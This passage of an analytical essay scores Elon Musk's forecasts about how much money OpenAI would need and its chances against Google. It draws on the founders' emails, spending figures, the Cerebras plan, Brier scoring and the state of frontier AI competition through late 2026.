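Musk was right about the amount of money OpenAI would need but wrong about the deadline. OpenAI now spends tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than he demanded.

The company published no accounts for 2019 to 2021, but it could not have been spending billions a year when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. By then it had received about $130 million in donations, a promise of $1 billion from Microsoft and smaller sums from other investors. Outside estimates of the cost of GPT-3's final training run range from about $5 million to $12 million.

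Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's expenses for 2022 were about $545 million, not counting stock options. The Information later reported that its losses had roughly doubled in 2022, which suggests spending of somewhat under $300 million in 2021. OpenAI had therefore never spent $1 billion in a year when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

OpenAI's spending reached the level in Musk's forecast about five years after his email. OpenAI was using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, owning and running that capacity would cost about $1.7 billion a year at the 2023 level and $5.1 billion a year at the 2024 level.

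These sums somewhat understate the resources behind OpenAI, because Microsoft bought the machines and OpenAI rented them. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI after 2019 reportedly cost several hundred million dollars, but adding that would still not bring the total to billions a year before 2022. Even the money Microsoft committed in 2019 and 2021 averages only $750 million a year over the four years to 2022.

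### Whether the billions were necessary

OpenAI may not have needed to spend billions. A company that can raise money easily may waste it, and Chinese laboratories have built strong models for much less. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million at chip rental prices. Turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, cost about $294,000 more.

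Those figures leave out most of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek noted that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI examined total research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. All three used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. But the two Chinese companies' entire research budgets were in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's.

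The usual reply is that these companies build on other laboratories' work. R1 came out four months after OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that this kind of training worked, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average from 2023. It costs less to reproduce an advance than to make it first, and Musk was talking about competing with Google, not matching its results months later.

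The reply is a good one, but it also helps explain how OpenAI managed on so little money before 2022. Karpathy had worried that Google would copy OpenAI's ideas for free, but in this case OpenAI built GPT-3 on the transformer, which came from Google.

Anthropic is a better test of what a leading laboratory needs, since it competes directly with OpenAI. It spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, according to the leaked accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). By August 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to Dina. Competing at the frontier in 2025 does seem to have required billions of dollars a year, but less than a third of what OpenAI spent.

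## Musk's forecast that OpenAI would fail against Google

On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its first staff that established organizations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin" but that he liked the odds. Three years later, he put OpenAI's chances against Google at 0%.

### From good odds to none

In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not get past 50% in two to three years but would likely pass 10%. He may have meant the chance that DeepMind would build AGI by early 2019, or the chance people would give it by then of eventually succeeding. DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019, which is unsurprising on either reading. In the same email, Musk said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so he may have deliberately overestimated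 Google.

Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". At the time he saw recruiting as the remedy, and said OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped".

By late 2017 the worry was money. According to OpenAI, Musk was told that the lab would eventually need $10 billion and replied that this seemed totally impossible. But OpenAI also says that in mid-January 2018 he congratulated the others on a successful fundraise, backed their plan to sell a digital currency and said they had solved the long-term funding problem. On January 31, he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

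Early the next morning, Musk forwarded Karpathy's case for OpenAI joining Tesla. He agreed that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", but thought that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small. "It just isn't zero," he added, which implies that he already thought OpenAI had no chance without Tesla.

On December 26, 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He also named the person he thought held humanity's future in his hands. OpenAI redacted the name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives it as Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Musk ended by saying he really hoped he was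 wrong.

### The evidence about Google

Musk sent the "certain failure" email less than an hour after Karpathy sent him a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, followed by Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure because some companies cared less about publishing.

Google's number of conference submissions was weak support for Musk's claim that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. The conference received more than 900 submissions that year, and Google submitted less than a tenth of them, although Karpathy wrote that night that Google owned "about a third of all research". Brockman replied to Musk that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers.

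The gap in computing power was better evidence. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a research group then separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000, though these were a competitor's guesses. OpenAI had 600. By these figures, Google Brain had about 167 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, and would still have had 20 times as many if OpenAI had reached the 5,000 Sutskever wanted. In his account, Google also did not pool its machines well. DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, and heavy use at Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas.

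DeepMind's budget, which Karpathy guessed had reached half a billion dollars a year, was also far larger than OpenAI's. But a large budget helps only if a company spends it on the right things, and nobody could tell from these numbers whether Google would.

In his reply on January 31, Brockman accepted that OpenAI had to "change trajectory" but not that it was failing. He counted two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program. This was generous to OpenAI, since AlphaZero had mastered chess, shogi and Go. He wanted "a major expansion of OpenAI", with custom chips, a massive data center and the best software team, all within three years. He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said OpenAI would not destroy the world to win a close race. He gave no probability of success, so his optimism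 can't be scored against Musk's forecast.

Altman came to share part of Musk's view. On October 1, 2020, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, he wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails. Microsoft had promised OpenAI a first $1 billion more than a year earlier.

### The Cerebras plan

In 2017 the founders had hoped to overtake Google with better chips. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. Cerebras, a California startup, planned to turn the whole wafer into a single processor, so that data could move between its cores without leaving the silicon. Sutskever wrote that exclusive access to these machines, "if they're real", would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

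Brockman discussed a merger with Musk the next day. Data Center Dynamics reported that another email from Sutskever listed upcoming tasks, including negotiating merger terms and doing more due diligence. By September he expected any purchase to go through Tesla, and he objected because Tesla's duty to its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission. The for-profit talks collapsed that day, and the merger never happened. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI could test a chip in August and that Cerebras would give others remote access in September, so OpenAI could no longer expect exclusive use.

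Glitchwire, a minor news site, quotes Brockman's trial testimony that the chips were "the compute we thought we were going to need". It also says he promised an "overwhelming hardware advantage" over Google in a 2017 email. Sutskever's July email contains the same phrase and is the safer source for what the founders believed.

The plan probably would not have helped much in the years that mattered, because Cerebras did not unveil its first processor until August 2019 and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on ordinary Nvidia GPUs in a Microsoft cluster.

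OpenAI became a major customer of Cerebras in 2026. Cerebras agreed to supply it with 750 megawatts of computing in stages, starting that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* put the deal's value at more than $10 billion, with construction running through 2028. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* reported that OpenAI could eventually receive 11% of Cerebras under the partnership. It also reported that the trial had revealed that Altman personally held about 89,000 shares and Brockman about 78,000.

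The deal is quite different from the 2017 plan. OpenAI wants Cerebras's machines for inference, to answer users faster, and it has no exclusive claim on them. Amazon is also a customer, and Oracle will offer them in its cloud from 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027*). Even when it wants speed, OpenAI doesn't always choose Cerebras. It ran the "Ultrafast" mode of its GPT-6.1 Sol model on Nvidia chips, and Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week (杨, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*). Altman responded by calling Cerebras a close partner.

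### How to score a 0% forecast

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast as a number from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible.

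Musk had little to gain by insisting on 0% rather than 1%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0% would score 0 if OpenAI failed and 1 if it succeeded, while a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001 or 0.9801. On average, 0% does better only if the true chance of success is below half a percent. The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes a forecast of 0% much more heavily if the event happens. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the forecast probability, which is about 4.6 for 1% and infinite for 0%.

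One outcome is usually weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But a single success refutes a forecast of 0%. Musk gave that number and explicitly ruled out 1%, though he may only have meant that OpenAI's position was hopeless.

Scoring Musk's forecast requires knowing whether OpenAI became relevant to Google and whether it first made the dramatic change that would void the forecast.

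### OpenAI and Google since 2018

OpenAI's research already mattered to Google when Musk wrote. In June 2018, OpenAI released the first GPT, a language model built on Google's transformer. That October, Google researchers introduced their own model, BERT, and made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two. Musk presumably meant something bigger by "relevant", such as being a serious rival in the race to AGI.

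By that standard, GPT-3 was a strong sign in 2020 that OpenAI could compete with Google. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Google's largest published language model at the time had 11 billion. DeepMind was still well ahead in other areas. Later that year, its AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory methods, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2024.

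ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, left little doubt that the company could compete with Google. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis, ending the split that Sutskever had described in 2017.

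Google then caught up. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro led a popular public ranking of chatbots in spring 2025, and after Google released Gemini 3 that November, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. The lead still changes hands. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1" in late October 2026. By November 17 it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to its post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

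No one in the published emails predicted Anthropic's rise. The emails describe a contest between Google and whoever could raise enough money to challenge it, with Facebook, Apple and Amazon as secondary players. In November 2017 Brockman listed quitting with Sutskever to do "our own thing" as an option, but a different group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, described Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's top competitors.

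OpenAI did all this without ever matching Google's resources. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion on data centers, equipment and other capital projects in 2026. That is about four times OpenAI's expected compute spending.

| Year | Alphabet's capital spending | OpenAI's compute bill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $13.2 billion | $30 million | 440 to 1 |
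| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $416 million | 76 to 1 |
| 2026 | Up to $205 billion | $50 billion | 4 to 1 |

The comparison is rough because Alphabet's spending also supports its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers, and because Alphabet buys equipment that lasts for years while OpenAI mostly rents. But these differences are much too small to explain the trend. Musk and Karpathy were right that Google would keep a big lead in resources, but they overestimated how much that would matter. OpenAI alarmed Google in 2022, when the ratio was still about 76 to 1.

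### Whether Microsoft's money voids the forecast

OpenAI has described the 0% email in two ways. In its December 2024 post, it wrote that Musk "told us we would fail". In January 2026, it wrote that he gave OpenAI no chance of success without billions of dollars, which makes the forecast conditional.

There is a good case that OpenAI met the condition. Microsoft's promise of $1 billion in July 2019 was far more than donors had given, and the compute bill grew about 14-fold between 2017 and 2022. Execution also changed, as OpenAI took on investors, made Altman its full-time chief executive, and in 2020 began selling access to its models. Musk's departure may have helped too. Altman testified that it raised morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), though Altman had an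 obvious interest in saying so.

Against this, Musk explained in the next paragraph of the email what he meant by a change in resources, asking for billions per year immediately. OpenAI was not yet spending that much when it released ChatGPT. If the condition required billions a year, it was not met in time, so the forecast still counts and gets a Brier score of 1. Altman's email of October 2020 supports this reading, since he evidently thought Microsoft's first billion had left OpenAI far short.

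The first argument is better. OpenAI changed dramatically when it replaced donations with a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, even if the change was smaller than Musk thought necessary. His 0% forecast assumed no dramatic change, so it is void and gets no score. But this defense also means he was wrong about the money, because OpenAI became relevant on much less than billions a year. If Microsoft's investment was not a dramatic change, he gave a 0% chance to something that happened.

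### Tesla and xAI

Musk first turned to Tesla to compete with Google. According to The Verge Today (2026), he wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI competing with "Google/Deepmind" and would try through Tesla.

Tesla went on to develop driving software and a humanoid robot, but no general-purpose model to rival Google's. In March 2023 Musk founded a separate company, xAI, which raised most of its money from outside investors, much as OpenAI had. In 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send thousands of chips reserved for Tesla to xAI and his social network X. In January 2026 Tesla said it would invest $2 billion in xAI. Fortune (2026) noted that SpaceX then merged with xAI.

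Bloomberg reported that much of Musk's early testimony at the trial that spring concerned the founders' search for enough money to compete with Google and other for-profit companies. His experience with xAI suggests that money was only part of the problem. The company built some of the world's largest data centers, and its training run for Grok 4 is the largest known. It has had more trouble keeping people, although Musk had told OpenAI's first staff in 2015 that recruiting the best people mattered most. In May 2026, The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* described a "talent exodus" from the merged company's AI division.

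On November 10, 2026, Musk said that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. By November 17, Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.
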